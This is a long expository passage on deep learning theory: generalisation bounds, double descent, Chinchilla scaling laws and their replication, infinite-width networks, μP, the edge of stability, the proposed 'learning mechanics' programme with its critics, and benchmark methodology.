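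They then constructed a case in which uniform convergence provably fails for a linear classifier, a much simpler model than a deep network. Each input has a signal part and a noise part. The signal is $2y\mathbf{u}$, where $y$ is the label, $+1$ or $-1$, and $\mathbf{u}$ is a fixed vector of squared length $1/n$. The noise has a very large number of random components, symmetric around zero, whose squares add up to about 32. Training sets the weights to the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its label. The classifier then predicts the sign of the weighted sum of an input's components.

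- On a new input, the signal contributes 4 in the direction of the correct label. The noise contributes almost nothing, because it is unrelated to the noise stored in the weights. The classifier is nearly always right.
- On a training example, the weights contain that example's own noise, which adds about 32. The total is 36, and the classifier is right again.
- If the noise in a training example is reversed, the total becomes 4 − 32 = −28, and the classifier is wrong.

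The learned rule therefore misclassifies every example in a copy of the training set with all its noise reversed. Because the noise is symmetric, this reversed copy was exactly as likely to be drawn as the original. A uniform bound may exclude a small fraction $\delta$ of samples, but it must exclude the same samples for every rule. If $\delta$ is at most a quarter, some training set and its reversed copy both remain. The rule learned from that training set has a true error near 0 and an error of 1 on the copy, so no uniform bound on the gap can be much below 1. This holds even if the class contains only rules that training produces, all of which have a tiny true error.

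Nagarajan and Kolter found a similar result in a real network, a wide two-layer one trained to tell apart points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.1. Its test error fell with more training data. But when they moved each training point to the other sphere and switched its label to match, the network misclassified all the moved points. They conjecture that gradient descent generally finds boundaries that are simple on a large scale, with tiny irregularities around the training points that rarely affect predictions on new data.

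The result is consistent with the theorem that ties PAC learning to finite VC dimension. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) points out that uniform convergence can be necessary for a class to be learnable and still fail to explain why one algorithm does well on one distribution. The result applies only to bounds that control the gap in both directions, as nearly all existing ones do, and it leaves open whether uniform convergence would work for networks trained with explicit regularisation.

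### Double descent

Classical statistics also predicts that models of intermediate size have the lowest test error. A model with too few parameters has high bias, which is error from missing real patterns. One with too many overfits and has high variance, which is error from depending too much on the particular sample. Because of this bias-variance trade-off, test error plotted against the number of parameters should form a U.

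In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018), Mikhail Belkin and colleagues extended the U-shaped curve into one they called double descent. As a model grows, its test error falls and then rises, as the textbooks predict, and peaks at about the size where the model can just fit every training example. Beyond that size the error falls again, sometimes below its earlier minimum.

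Linear regression shows where the peak comes from. Suppose there are 100 training examples whose target values contain random noise of variance 1, and the inputs have $d$ independent, normally distributed features, each with one parameter. A standard calculation shows that noise in the training data adds an average of $d/(99-d)$ to the squared error on new data when $d$ is below 99, and $100/(d-101)$ when $d$ is above 101.

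| Parameters | 50 | 90 | 98 | 110 | 200 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error due to noise | 1.0 | 10 | 98 | 11 | 1.0 | 0.11 |

With 100 parameters, exactly one setting fits all 100 examples, including their noise, and its weights are often huge. With more parameters, infinitely many settings fit perfectly. Gradient descent started from zero finds the one with the smallest weights, which spreads the noise over many parameters. The total error falls a second time only if this solution also captures the real pattern, and whether it does depends on the data.

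Double descent therefore also occurs outside neural networks. Belkin and colleagues also found it in random forests, which are collections of decision trees. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, traces it back at least to work by Manfred Opper and colleagues in 1989. It may have escaped wider notice because the peak can be narrow. *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) notes that finding the peak can require testing many closely spaced model sizes.

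### Bounds based on description length

A different family of bounds avoids the problem of random labels by treating rules unequally. Before seeing any data, one assigns each rule $h$ a weight $P(h)$, with all the weights adding up to at most 1. The proof for finite classes allowed every rule the same share of the total failure probability $\delta$. Now each rule gets the share $\delta P(h)$. Setting the one-sided form of Hoeffding's bound, $e^{-2nt^2}$, equal to this share and solving for $t$ shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every rule satisfies

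$$R(h)\ \le\ \hat R(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(h)} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{2n}},$$

where $R(h)$ is the true error and $\hat R(h)$ the training error. The class can be infinite, as long as its rules can be listed.

A natural choice is to give more weight to rules with short descriptions, as Solomonoff did. If a compressed file of $C$ bits specifies the trained model, then $\ln(1/P(h))$ is at most $C\ln 2 + 2\ln C$. The bound therefore depends on the compressed size of the trained model, not on how many parameters it has or how many other functions it could have represented.

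With 50,000 images, the Inception network would have to compress to about 117,000 bits, or 0.07 bits per parameter, even to bring the penalty below 0.9. A penalty of 0.1 would require about 1,400 bits. But the bound does distinguish real labels from random ones. A network that reproduces 50,000 random labels contains all the information in them. Each choice among ten categories carries 3.3 bits, so the network's description almost certainly needs at least about 166,000 bits. At that length the penalty exceeds 1, and the bound correctly gives no guarantee.

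PAC-Bayes bounds, which David McAllester introduced in the late 1990s, extend the idea to a distribution $Q$ over parameter settings. One can picture a network that adds random noise to its weights each time it makes a prediction. In simplified form, the theorem gives

$$R(Q)\ \le\ \hat R(Q) + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) + \ln\frac{n}{\delta}}{2(n-1)}}.$$

Here $R(Q)$ and $\hat R(Q)$ are averages over the noise, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)$ measures how much $Q$ differs from the distribution $P$ fixed in advance. If the weights can vary widely without raising the training error, $Q$ can be broad and the divergence can be small. Such weights can also be compressed by storing them with fewer digits.

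Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, were the first to obtain nonvacuous error bounds for trained networks with more parameters than examples. (A bound on error is vacuous if it is at least 100%, or at least the error rate of guessing.) They trained networks with between 326,000 and 2.4 million parameters on 55,000 MNIST images to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. They then searched for the most noise they could add to each network's weights while keeping the training error low. The bounds on the error of the noisy networks ranged from 16% to 22%. A network trained on random labels can do no better than guess on new examples, and its bound was 135%, which is vacuous.

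The noisy networks' measured test error was about 3%, so the bounds were at least five times too high. The bounds also apply only to the noisy networks, not the original ones, whose test error was below 2%. Later work did better on the harder images of CIFAR-10. Wilson reports that in 2022 Sanae Lotfi and colleagues bounded the error of a network with millions of parameters at 16.6%, with at least 95% probability.

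### Extending the bounds to language models

A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, derived an error bound for GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters. They treated whole documents as the examples because neighbouring tokens are not independent. They made the model compressible by training it so that a much shorter list of numbers determined all its weights. Under the resulting bound, the model's first guess at the next token is wrong at most 96.41% of the time, compared with 99.99% for random guessing.

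This guarantee is very weak, and it covers a poor model. The compressed version often wrote ungrammatical text and needed 10.5 bits per token to encode new text. The ordinary version needed only 4.35, but its bound was vacuous. Lotfi and colleagues also report that larger models have better bounds, but the evidence is mixed. The bound on bits per token improved from 12.12 for the model with 124 million parameters to 12.01 for the one with 849 million, while the bound on wrong first guesses showed no clear improvement.

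In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) obtained much stronger bounds by treating tokens, instead of documents, as the data points. The tokens did not have to be independent, because they used an inequality for martingales, which are sequences of random quantities in which each step may depend on the earlier ones. With 1.2 trillion tokens, they no longer needed such drastic compression. They used versions of Meta's LLaMA2 models with about 2 bits per parameter, which still write good text.

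For the version with 7 billion parameters, the bound on wrong first guesses was 47.5%. The formula gives a penalty of roughly 6 percentage points for 14 billion bits and 1.2 trillion tokens, so most of the 47.5% is the model's error on the sampled text. Some of that error is unavoidable, because several words can often follow the same opening. The version with 70 billion parameters fits the text better, but its penalty is about 20 points, which raises the bound to 58.3% and makes the guarantee weaker.

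The token-level bound is also limited to the case where the openings in the data stay the same and only the next tokens are drawn again. It does not cover new openings, which are what people give a language model in practice. Lotfi and colleagues reply that next tokens vary enough for the bounded quantity to be informative. They estimated it for GPT-2 models of different sizes and found that it correlated almost perfectly with performance on other tasks. This makes the quantity a good indicator for those models, but the correlation does not extend the theorem to new openings.

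A simple test on fresh data gives a tighter guarantee than any of these bounds. With 10,000 test images, Hoeffding's inequality implies with 99% confidence that the true error is at most 1.5 percentage points above the measured error. The other bounds are interesting because they relate generalisation to a property of the trained model, which a test score does not.

### Wilson's case, and what it leaves unexplained

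Wilson, who co-wrote both papers on language models, argues that theorists used the wrong part of learning theory. In his view, "understanding deep learning does not require rethinking generalization, and it never did". One way to prevent overfitting is to restrict the hypothesis class. Another is to allow almost any function but prefer simple ones among those that fit the data. He calls this preference a soft inductive bias.

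Wilson's main example is a polynomial with terms up to $x^{150}$. Training minimises the error on the data plus a penalty $\sum_j \gamma^j w_j^2$, where $w_j$ is the coefficient of $x^j$ and $\gamma$ is greater than 1, so it penalises high powers more than low ones. If the data lie on a straight line, the best solution is close to that line, and if they follow a complicated curve, it uses higher powers. With enough emphasis on fitting the data, the polynomial, like the Inception network, can fit pure noise perfectly and still generalise well on data with structure, which is known as benign overfitting. Wilson also reproduced Zhang and colleagues' experiments with partly random labels on CIFAR-10, using a Gaussian process, a standard statistical method that is not a neural network.

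The description-length bounds are the formal part of Wilson's argument. In 2021 Zhang and colleagues proposed that any explanation of generalisation must give different results for real and random labels. Compressed size passes this test, but the VC dimension fails it. Wilson also responds to the no-free-lunch theorem, which averages over all possible labellings. He argues that real data, like the functions neural networks are biased towards, tend to have short descriptions, so one general-purpose method can succeed on many real problems.

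He shows that harmless overfitting and double descent are not unique to deep learning. The bounds also prove that a model that fits its data and has a short description will generalise, but they assume that training produces such a model. In 2017, Dziugaite and Roy found broad regions of good solutions around the trained networks, but explicitly left open whether gradient descent must end up in such regions.

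Wilson argues that simple solutions are easy to find because they take up most of the space of possible weight settings. A solution occupies a large volume of this space when many weights can change without affecting the fit, and such solutions tend to be compressible. Their share of the volume may also grow as the network grows. If so, gradient descent needs no special bias towards them. Wilson cites experiments in which researchers drew weights at random until they found a good fit, and the resulting networks generalised about as well as networks trained in the usual way. This leaves the question of why simple functions take up so much of the space in the networks people build. Wilson calls the stronger preference of larger models for compressible solutions "a fascinating open question", and Lotfi and colleagues likewise wrote in their first paper on language models that the mechanism is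 not clear.

Nagarajan and Kolter's result also applies to PAC-Bayes bounds and to bounds that give each rule its own value. In their linear example, the weights store noise from every training example, and no bound of these kinds explains why the classifier generalises. Deleting the noise would leave a tiny model with a good bound, but that would be a different classifier. Compressibility is therefore sufficient for generalisation but not necessary. Nagarajan and Kolter suspect that the successful bounds for neural networks also depend on changing the classifier, because compressing a network or adding noise to its weights may remove the irregularities that prevent a good bound.

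Wilson says one distinctive feature of deep learning is that networks learn their own measure of similarity, so that two photographs of faces turned at the same angle count as similar even if their pixels differ greatly. He says it is not entirely clear why networks do this so efficiently.

The bounds also come too late to guide design, since calculating one requires the trained model's training error and compressed size. They partly meet the third of the four standards, because they certify some finished models, but they do not meet the fourth. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) still write in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that neural networks generalise better than classical theory can guarantee or explain. They favour a theory that would follow the course of training and aim to predict typical behaviour accurately, even where it cannot give a worst-case guarantee.

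## Predicting how large networks train

Some deep learning theorists calculate what should happen in a typical training run, rather than in the worst case, and then train networks to test the prediction. Physicists use the same approach to find the pressure of a gas. They calculate an average, which is almost always right because a gas has so many molecules.

Neural networks suit this kind of study because engineers write the architecture and the training rule, and can record every weight at every step. Nguyen points out that mathematics and code specify a network completely, whereas in the physical sciences the mathematical model is separate from the material object. But prediction is hard because billions of weights interact in non-linear ways and nobody has a good mathematical description of real data.

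### Scaling laws

The loss of a language model is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 2 means the model is about as uncertain as someone guessing among $e^2$, or about 7.4, equally likely tokens. A scaling law is an empirical formula for predicting this loss from the model's size, the amount of training data and the amount of computation used in training.

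Companies want such a formula because they can usually afford to train their largest model only once and must decide beforehand how to divide the budget between a bigger model and more text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most of any budget increase on a bigger model. Under their recommendation, a company with ten times the budget would train a model with 5.5 times as many parameters on 1.8 times as many tokens.

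Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, came to a different answer. Training runs usually lower the learning rate gradually towards the end. Kaplan and colleagues had used one fixed schedule for all their models and read off losses partway through, which made short runs look worse than they are. Hoffmann and colleagues matched the schedule to the length of each run. They trained more than 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and fitted the final losses with the formula

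$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^\alpha} + \frac{B}{D^\beta},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss of an ideal predictor, which is above zero because text is partly unpredictable. The size term $A/N^\alpha$ is the extra loss of a model with only $N$ parameters, and the data term $B/D^\beta$ is the extra loss from training on only $D$ tokens.

Their fit gave $E = 1.6934$, $A = 406.4$, $\alpha = 0.3392$, $B = 410.7$ and $\beta = 0.2849$. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the calculation is

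$$L = 1.6934 + \frac{406.4}{(7\times10^{10})^{0.3392}} + \frac{410.7}{(1.4\times10^{12})^{0.2849}} \approx 1.693 + 0.085 + 0.142 \approx 1.92.$$

Two years later, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to replicate the fit. They did not have the original data, so they recovered 240 of the runs from the positions and colours of the dots in a published graph. Their constants are $E = 1.8172$, $A = 482.01$, $\alpha = 0.3478$, $B = 2085.43$ and $\beta = 0.3658$. The table applies both sets to the model above, which Hoffmann and colleagues called Chinchilla, and to Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. Training the two models took about the same amount of computation. (The terms are rounded, so a row may miss its total by 0.001.)

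| Constants | Model | $E$ | Size term | Data term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | Chinchilla | 1.693 | 0.085 | 0.142 | 1.921 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | Gopher | 1.693 | 0.053 | 0.221 | 1.967 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | Chinchilla | 1.817 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | Gopher | 1.817 | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.000 |

Both fits favour Chinchilla, and the losses they predict for it differ by less than 3%. However, with unlimited parameters and data, the loss would fall by another 0.23 according to the 2022 constants but by only 0.16 according to the replication.

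The original fit was poor for two reasons. Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded $\beta$ to 0.28 in print, which inflates a typical data term by about 13% and raises the loss calculated for Chinchilla to 1.94. Their fitting program had also stopped too early, as they later confirmed, because it averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up. The same fault made the error margins so narrow that justifying them would have taken about 600,000 training runs. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) concludes that fits to so few data points leave a lot of uncertainty. Even in the replication, the standard error of $B$ is more than half of $B$. The 2022 constants still appear in later work, such as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

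The formula also determines how to divide a fixed compute budget $C$ between parameters and tokens. Training takes about $6ND$ arithmetic operations, so doubling the parameters means halving the tokens. The loss is lowest when a small shift from tokens to parameters would lower the size term as much as it raises the data term, which happens when $\alpha A/N^\alpha = \beta B/D^\beta$. The best number of tokens per parameter therefore changes with the budget as $C^{(\alpha-\beta)/(\alpha+\beta)}$. The two exponents are nearly equal, so this ratio hardly changes, and size and data should grow at nearly the same rate (*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, 2025).

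The replication puts the best ratio at about 20 tokens per parameter, whereas the faulty constants imply about 70. Hoffmann and colleagues had used 20, because two other methods of analysing their runs supported that ratio. This ratio only minimises the training loss for a fixed training budget, so a company that expects millions of users may prefer a smaller model trained on far more text, because it costs less to run.

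Hoffmann and colleagues used smaller training runs to predict that the best model for Gopher's computing budget would have between 40 and 70 billion parameters. In one of their three analyses, the largest budget was $3\times10^{21}$ operations, about 1/190 of Gopher's. They tested the prediction by training Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, and it predicted text better than Gopher on every part of a standard collection. They caution that some of the test text may have been in Chinchilla's larger training set, and that Chinchilla and Gopher were the only full-scale runs they could compare. They also saw signs that the best model size grows more slowly at high budgets than a power law implies.

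This method makes predictions across a wide range of scales, but its constants come from hundreds of experiments rather than from a theory of networks. Kepler's laws were also based on observations before Newton explained them.

### Infinitely wide networks

Other theorists start from the training rule and derive what it must do. Suppose gradient descent adjusts a network's parameters $\theta$ to fit one example $x'$ with the label $y'$, using the squared error as the loss. It moves each parameter in proportion to that parameter's influence on the output $f(x')$. The move also changes the output on every other input $x$, by approximately

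$$-\eta\,\big(f(x') - y'\big)\,K(x,x'), \qquad K(x,x') = \nabla_\theta f(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x'),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The function $K$, known as the neural tangent kernel, measures how far a correction on one input carries over to another. If $K$ is large for two photographs of cats, correcting the network on one photograph also shifts its output on the other.

In an ordinary network, $K$ changes as the weights change, which makes training hard to calculate. Arthur Jacot and colleagues showed in 2018 that $K$ stays constant during training if the network is infinitely wide and its weights start at the usual scale. The errors on the training set then split into independent patterns, and each training step multiplies a pattern by $1-\eta\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the corresponding eigenvalue of $K$. With $\eta = 0.01$, a pattern with $\lambda = 10$ shrinks by a tenth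 at every step and is almost gone after 100 steps, while a pattern with $\lambda = 0.1$ loses less than a tenth of its size over the same 100 steps.

Theorists can therefore calculate which patterns such a network learns first and, given the structure of the data, predict its average test error. Simon and colleagues report that these calculations match experiments and reproduce double descent.

$K$ stays fixed because each weight barely moves. For example, a final layer might multiply the signal of each of $n$ units by a weight of ordinary size, add up the results and divide the total by $\sqrt n$. With a million units, a coordinated change of about a thousandth in each weight changes the output by about 1. The network can therefore fit its examples without changing what any unit responds to, which theorists call lazy training.

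Dividing by $n$ instead of $\sqrt n$ means that the weights have to change by about 1 to change the output by 1, and the units come to respond to different things. In this regime, called rich training, the network learns features, which means at minimum that its internal responses to a given input change during training.

An experiment by Lénaïc Chizat and colleagues, which Simon and colleagues repeated, shows the difference in an ordinary finite network. They trained a network with 200 hidden units to imitate one with three. When they multiplied the larger network's output by 0.1, its weights grew and gathered around the three directions that the smaller network used. When they multiplied the output by 30, the loss still fell, but the weights hardly moved.

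Lazy networks are easy to solve mathematically, but they can't adapt their features to the task. They therefore typically need more examples than real networks do, and calculations based on the kernel are too pessimistic about real networks. Simon and colleagues take this as a sign that the kernel limit is the wrong one to study, although they cite evidence that fine-tuning a trained language model on a new task comes close to it.

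Many theorists nevertheless believe that a real network approximates some infinite one, as a weather simulation on a grid approximates continuous air. Simon and colleagues call this the Discretization Hypothesis and say it would be refuted by a benefit of finite size that no other method can achieve. Theorists must choose the limit carefully, because a network of unlimited size trained on a fixed amount of data can fit the data perfectly, and the size term of a scaling law then disappears. To explain that term, they probably have to let parameters and data grow together, as in Hoffmann and colleagues' recipe.

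### Carrying a learning rate from small networks to large ones

The learning rate is a hyperparameter, a setting that engineers choose before training. A rate that is too low wastes computation, and one that is too high makes training fail. Engineers normally find a good value by trying several, which is impractical when one run costs millions of dollars. Values that work for a small network usually fail for a large one.

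A rough calculation shows why. A hidden unit sums $n$ products, each of a weight and an input of size about 1. The starting weights are random, so the products partly cancel, and weights of size $1/\sqrt n$ keep the sum near 1. A training step moves all the weights in directions that change the sum the same way, so their effects add up. Under Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent, each step moves every weight by roughly the learning rate $\eta$, which changes the sum by about $\eta n$. With $\eta = 0.001$, the change is 0.26 in a network of width 256 but 8.2 in one of width 8,192, enough to overwhelm the original sum. Dividing the learning rate by 32, the ratio of the widths, brings the change back to 0.26.

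The maximal update parameterisation, or μP, applies this reasoning to every layer. Greg Yang and Edward Hu wrote each setting as a constant times a power of the width $n$, $\eta = \eta_0 \cdot n^c$, and asked which exponents keep training stable and non-trivial as $n$ grows. Under every acceptable choice, the features either stay frozen, as in lazy training, or keep changing. μP is the choice for which they change, and it leaves only $\eta_0$ to tune.

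Yang and colleagues tested μP in 2022 by training transformers, the type of network behind language models, at several widths on text from Wikipedia. With the usual settings, the best learning rate fell as the networks got wider. Under μP, the best rate stayed nearly constant, so engineers can find it on a small network and use it on a large one.

The proof covers the limit of infinite width, and Simon and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't fully explain why the method works so well at the widths people use. For transfer to be useful, the best settings must stabilise quickly as width grows. Later studies suggest that this happens because a few properties of the weight matrices stabilise quickly, but this has not been proved.

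Similar reasoning applies to the batch size, the number of examples averaged in each step. Doubling both the batch size and the learning rate, and taking half as many steps, barely changes how plain stochastic gradient descent proceeds. For Adam, theory suggests multiplying the learning rate by $\sqrt2$ instead when the batch size doubles. Neither rule determines which batch size to choose, since larger batches save time but use more computation.

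### The edge of stability

The learning rate $\eta$ also affects where training goes in the space of weights. The sharpness of the loss at a point in this space is its curvature in the most steeply curved direction (formally, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives). For the loss $\tfrac12\lambda x^2$, the sharpness is $\lambda$, and a step of gradient descent changes $x$ to $(1-\eta\lambda)x$. The steps approach the minimum only if $1-\eta\lambda$ lies between −1 and 1, so $\lambda$ must be below $2/\eta$.

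With a learning rate of $\eta = 0.02$, the sharpness limit $2/\eta$ is 100. At a sharpness of 90, each step jumps across the valley and lands 20% closer to the bottom. At 110, each step lands 20% further away, and after 20 steps $x$ is 38 times as far from the bottom as at the start. The classical advice is therefore to choose $\eta$ small enough to keep the sharpness below $2/\eta$.

In 2021, Jeremy Cohen and colleagues trained three architectures on CIFAR-10, using all the training images in every step. In each case the sharpness rose to about $2/\eta$, the limit for stability, then hovered there while the loss continued to fall. With a smaller learning rate, the sharpness settled at a higher value. Cohen and colleagues called this regime the edge of stability.

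In a valley of constant sharpness, the oscillations would grow forever, but in a real landscape the sharpness varies from place to place. Suppose it depends on a second coordinate $y$, so that the loss is $\tfrac12 s(y)x^2$. The slope in the $y$ direction is $\tfrac12 s'(y)x^2$, so the larger the oscillation in $x$, the harder gradient descent pushes $y$ towards lower sharpness. Once the sharpness drops below $2/\eta$, the oscillation dies down, the sharpness begins to rise again, and the cycle repeats. Alex Damian and colleagues worked out this mechanism for general losses in 2022.

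In 2025, Cohen and colleagues replaced the jagged path of training with a smooth one that descends the loss while being penalised for curvature. They showed that this smooth path closely matches the one real networks take under several optimisers. The learning rate then matters mainly by setting the strength of the penalty. This result comes closer to a mechanics in the physicist's sense than any of the others, because it gives an equation of motion that researchers can check against the measured path.

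However, it applies to training on all the data at once, whereas practitioners use small random batches. Nobody has yet explained quantitatively why sharpness rises in realistic networks. It is also unclear how sharpness affects performance on new data. In *thoughts on learning mechanics*, a researcher in this area writes that he has always been suspicious of the idea that flat solutions generalise better, and guesses that flatness is a proxy for some more basic property.

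### The proposal for a learning mechanics

In April 2026, Simon and 13 co-authors argued that results like these are the beginnings of a single theory, which they named learning mechanics. It would study how the loss moves a network's weights during training, much as mechanics studies how forces move bodies. They want it to start from the training rule, make numerical predictions that experiments can refute, and describe averages instead of individual weights. They are partly assessing their own research, since the co-authors include Jacot and Cohen, whose work the paper cites.

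Simon and colleagues present five lines of evidence, including useful limits such as infinite width, simple empirical laws such as scaling laws and the edge of stability, and the theory of hyperparameters, whose main success is μP.

Another line of evidence consists of simplified networks that theorists can solve exactly. In a deep linear network, each layer only multiplies and adds, with no non-linear function in between. The network as a whole can represent nothing more than a single linear layer could, but its training is non-linear and resembles that of real networks. In the smallest case, the output is $abx$, where $a$ and $b$ are two weights, and the right answer is $sx$. If the weights start equal, their product $u = ab$ obeys

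$$\frac{du}{dt} = 2u(s-u),$$

which gives an S-shaped curve, flat at first, then steep, then flat again. Starting from $u = 0.001$, a component with $s = 4$ is half learned at time 1.0, and one with $s = 1$ only at time 3.5. At time 1.0 the network has learned less than 1% of the weaker component. Andrew Saxe and colleagues showed in 2014 that larger linear networks learn the components of a task one after another in this way, strongest first. Ordinary networks also tend to learn simple patterns before complicated ones.

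The remaining evidence is that very different systems behave alike. Image generators with different architectures can produce nearly identical pictures when they start from the same random noise. The internal representations of language models and vision models grow more alike as the models improve, although a 2026 study found that this depends heavily on how one measures similarity. Behaviour common to many systems can't depend on the details of any one of them, which gives some reason to expect a simple explanation.

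Simon and colleagues acknowledge that "theory plays little role in the day-to-day practice of deep learning", and that training and applying large models remains "more alchemy than science". The title of their paper is a forecast. Physicists have started to cite the paper, for instance in *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality* (2026), though citations show only that they are interested in it. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) reviews the tradition the paper belongs to.

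### Objections to the programme

Simon and colleagues reply to several objections. The first is that capable people have looked for such a theory for decades and failed. They answer that large networks, and the regularities found in them, are recent, that the field now attracts many more people from physics and mathematics, and that other sciences also took decades. This shows that the past failure isn't decisive, but it gives no reason to expect success. The dates offer a little support, since the results on wide networks, μP and the edge of stability all appeared after 2017.

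*Quick Paper Review*, a response posted on the forum LessWrong, objects that the research has mostly explained facts people already knew. That is partly true of the results above. Cohen and colleagues discovered the edge of stability by experiment, and the explanation came afterwards. Scaling laws predicted Chinchilla's advantage, but they summarise experimental results. μP is the clearest exception, because researchers derived its scaling rule from theory and then confirmed it in experiments on networks of different widths.

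The reviewer accepts μP as an exception but says that one can also find its rules by experiment or derive them from a toy model. The calculation with $\eta n$ above supports him, as it needs no advanced mathematics. However, it doesn't show that stable training must either freeze the features or let them change, and nobody thought to look for that until a theorist asked about infinite width. A prediction is just as useful if its derivation is simple, so the objection only weakens the claim that engineers need the elaborate theory.

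Another objection is that the systems that theorists understand are far too simple to reveal much about language models. Simon and colleagues concede that a theory of language models will take a long time. In the meantime they expect "local theories" of particular parts to be useful, and they mention scaling laws, μP, new optimisers, and methods for tracing a model's output back to its training data. The reviewer reports that engineers he has talked to say academic theory of this kind has not helped them with language models. This evidence is informal, but it agrees with Simon and colleagues' own account of daily practice.

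Some critics say that people care about what a model does, and that a theory of weights and averages can't explain that. Simon and colleagues answer that learning mechanics would be the physics of deep learning. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to identify the internal mechanisms of trained networks, would be its biology, and the study of a model's abilities and goals would be its psychology. This answer concedes much of the criticism, since nobody can predict how a person will behave from knowing physics. The reviewer adds that learning mechanics does not try to find the algorithm that a particular network has learned. He thinks that even if it succeeded completely, it would fall short of the theory of deep learning promised in the title.

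The objection that the field needs a theory of data rather than of networks has better support. Zhang and colleagues' experiment with random labels showed that the same network with the same settings can generalise well or not at all, depending on the data. One reader of the review argues that the explanation probably lies in the data, because sophisticated theories of training have had so little to offer for the best language models. The reviewer replies that learning also depends on the learner, since a rock would not generalise however much data it was given. Simon and colleagues say that both theories are necessary, which seems right, but they have made much more progress on the theory of networks than on the theory of data. They also doubt that AI systems working alone will produce the theory before people do.

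### What the theory cannot yet predict

Nobody can calculate the exponents of a scaling law before doing the experiments. The exponents matter in practice because halving the size term takes 7.3 times as many parameters when $\alpha = 0.3478$, but only four times as many when $\alpha = 0.5$.

In 2023, Eric Michaud and colleagues suggested that power laws arise because a model learns many separate skills, starting with those it needs most often. Suppose that the $k$th most common skill comes up with a frequency proportional to $k^{-(1+\gamma)}$. A model that has learned the first $n$ skills still does poorly on the rest, whose total frequency is roughly proportional to $n^{-\gamma}$, which is a power law. The model may learn each skill suddenly, but the average over thousands of them looks smooth. Predicting the exponent would require measuring $\gamma$ from the text itself, and it is not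 obvious what counts as one skill. Other explanations are based on the number of dimensions along which data really vary, or on the way networks pack many features into few units.

All these accounts produce power laws, so a good fit doesn't distinguish between them, but correctly predicting the exponent would. According to *thoughts on learning mechanics*, a correct prediction would also suggest that theorists had the right concepts for the data, the architecture and the training method, because the exponent depends on all three at once. Simon and colleagues note recent progress, including a 2026 paper by Francesco Cagnetta and colleagues that derives scaling laws from the statistics of natural language, but still judge that no framework can reliably predict the exponents in realistic settings.

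Describing natural data is the harder problem, and it is partly why the exponents are missing. Theorists know some regularities. Word frequencies follow a power law, for example, and images and sentences consist of parts within parts. But for exact calculations, theorists usually have to assume far simpler data, such as inputs drawn from a normal distribution and labels that depend on one hidden direction in those inputs. *thoughts on learning mechanics* calls such models the closest thing to a theory of data, and its author has yet to find one that satisfies him. The constants of a scaling law also depend on the data. Besiroglu and colleagues cite a study in which higher-quality text lowered the best number of tokens per parameter, so a company that changes its data can't simply reuse the old ratio.

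Even a perfect prediction of a model's loss would not establish what the model can do. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) describes loss as an imperfect proxy for performance on language tasks. For example, Chinchilla was better than Gopher at predicting text but did worse in four of 57 examination subjects: college mathematics, econometrics, formal logic and moral scenarios. It did equally well in two subjects and better in the other 51, and its average score was 67.6%, against 60.0% for Gopher. Hoffmann and colleagues also found almost no difference in how much toxic text the two models wrote.

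Part of the reason is that the loss is an average over all tokens. If one token in 10,000 depends on formal logic, and a model that can't do logic has a loss 5 higher on each of those tokens, its average loss is only 0.0005 higher. The difference between Gopher and Chinchilla in the table is at least 50 times as large. An ability can therefore appear or disappear without visibly changing the loss that scaling laws predict, so engineers have to test for it directly.

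## How applied machine learning finds out what works

Engineers test what a model can do mainly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a shared scoring rule. Hardt (2025) summarises the method in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*: split the data into a training set and a test set, do anything at all with the training set, rank the models on the test set, and let people compete. He compares this to the philosopher Michael Strevens's "iron rule" of science, under which scientists may get their ideas from anywhere as long as they settle their disagreements by experiment.

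### From a benchmark to a larger run

Suppose an engineer has an idea for a better optimiser, the rule that uses gradients to update the weights. She picks a baseline, usually the best method in common use, and changes nothing except the optimiser. She searches for good hyperparameters for both methods, compares them on a model small enough to train dozens of times, and trains a larger model only if the new optimiser does better. If her idea has several parts, she removes them one at a time to see which ones matter, a procedure called an ablation study.

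Such a comparison is easy to get wrong. For language models, the usual baseline is AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks every weight slightly at each step. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimisers, lists nine groups of settings that researchers should tune to make the comparison with AdamW fair, including the learning rate, the batch size and the length of the warm-up. Trying every combination of three values for each of nine settings would take $3^9$, or 19,683, training runs, so nobody does it. But if researchers tune their own method carefully and leave AdamW at its defaults, their method will look better than it is.

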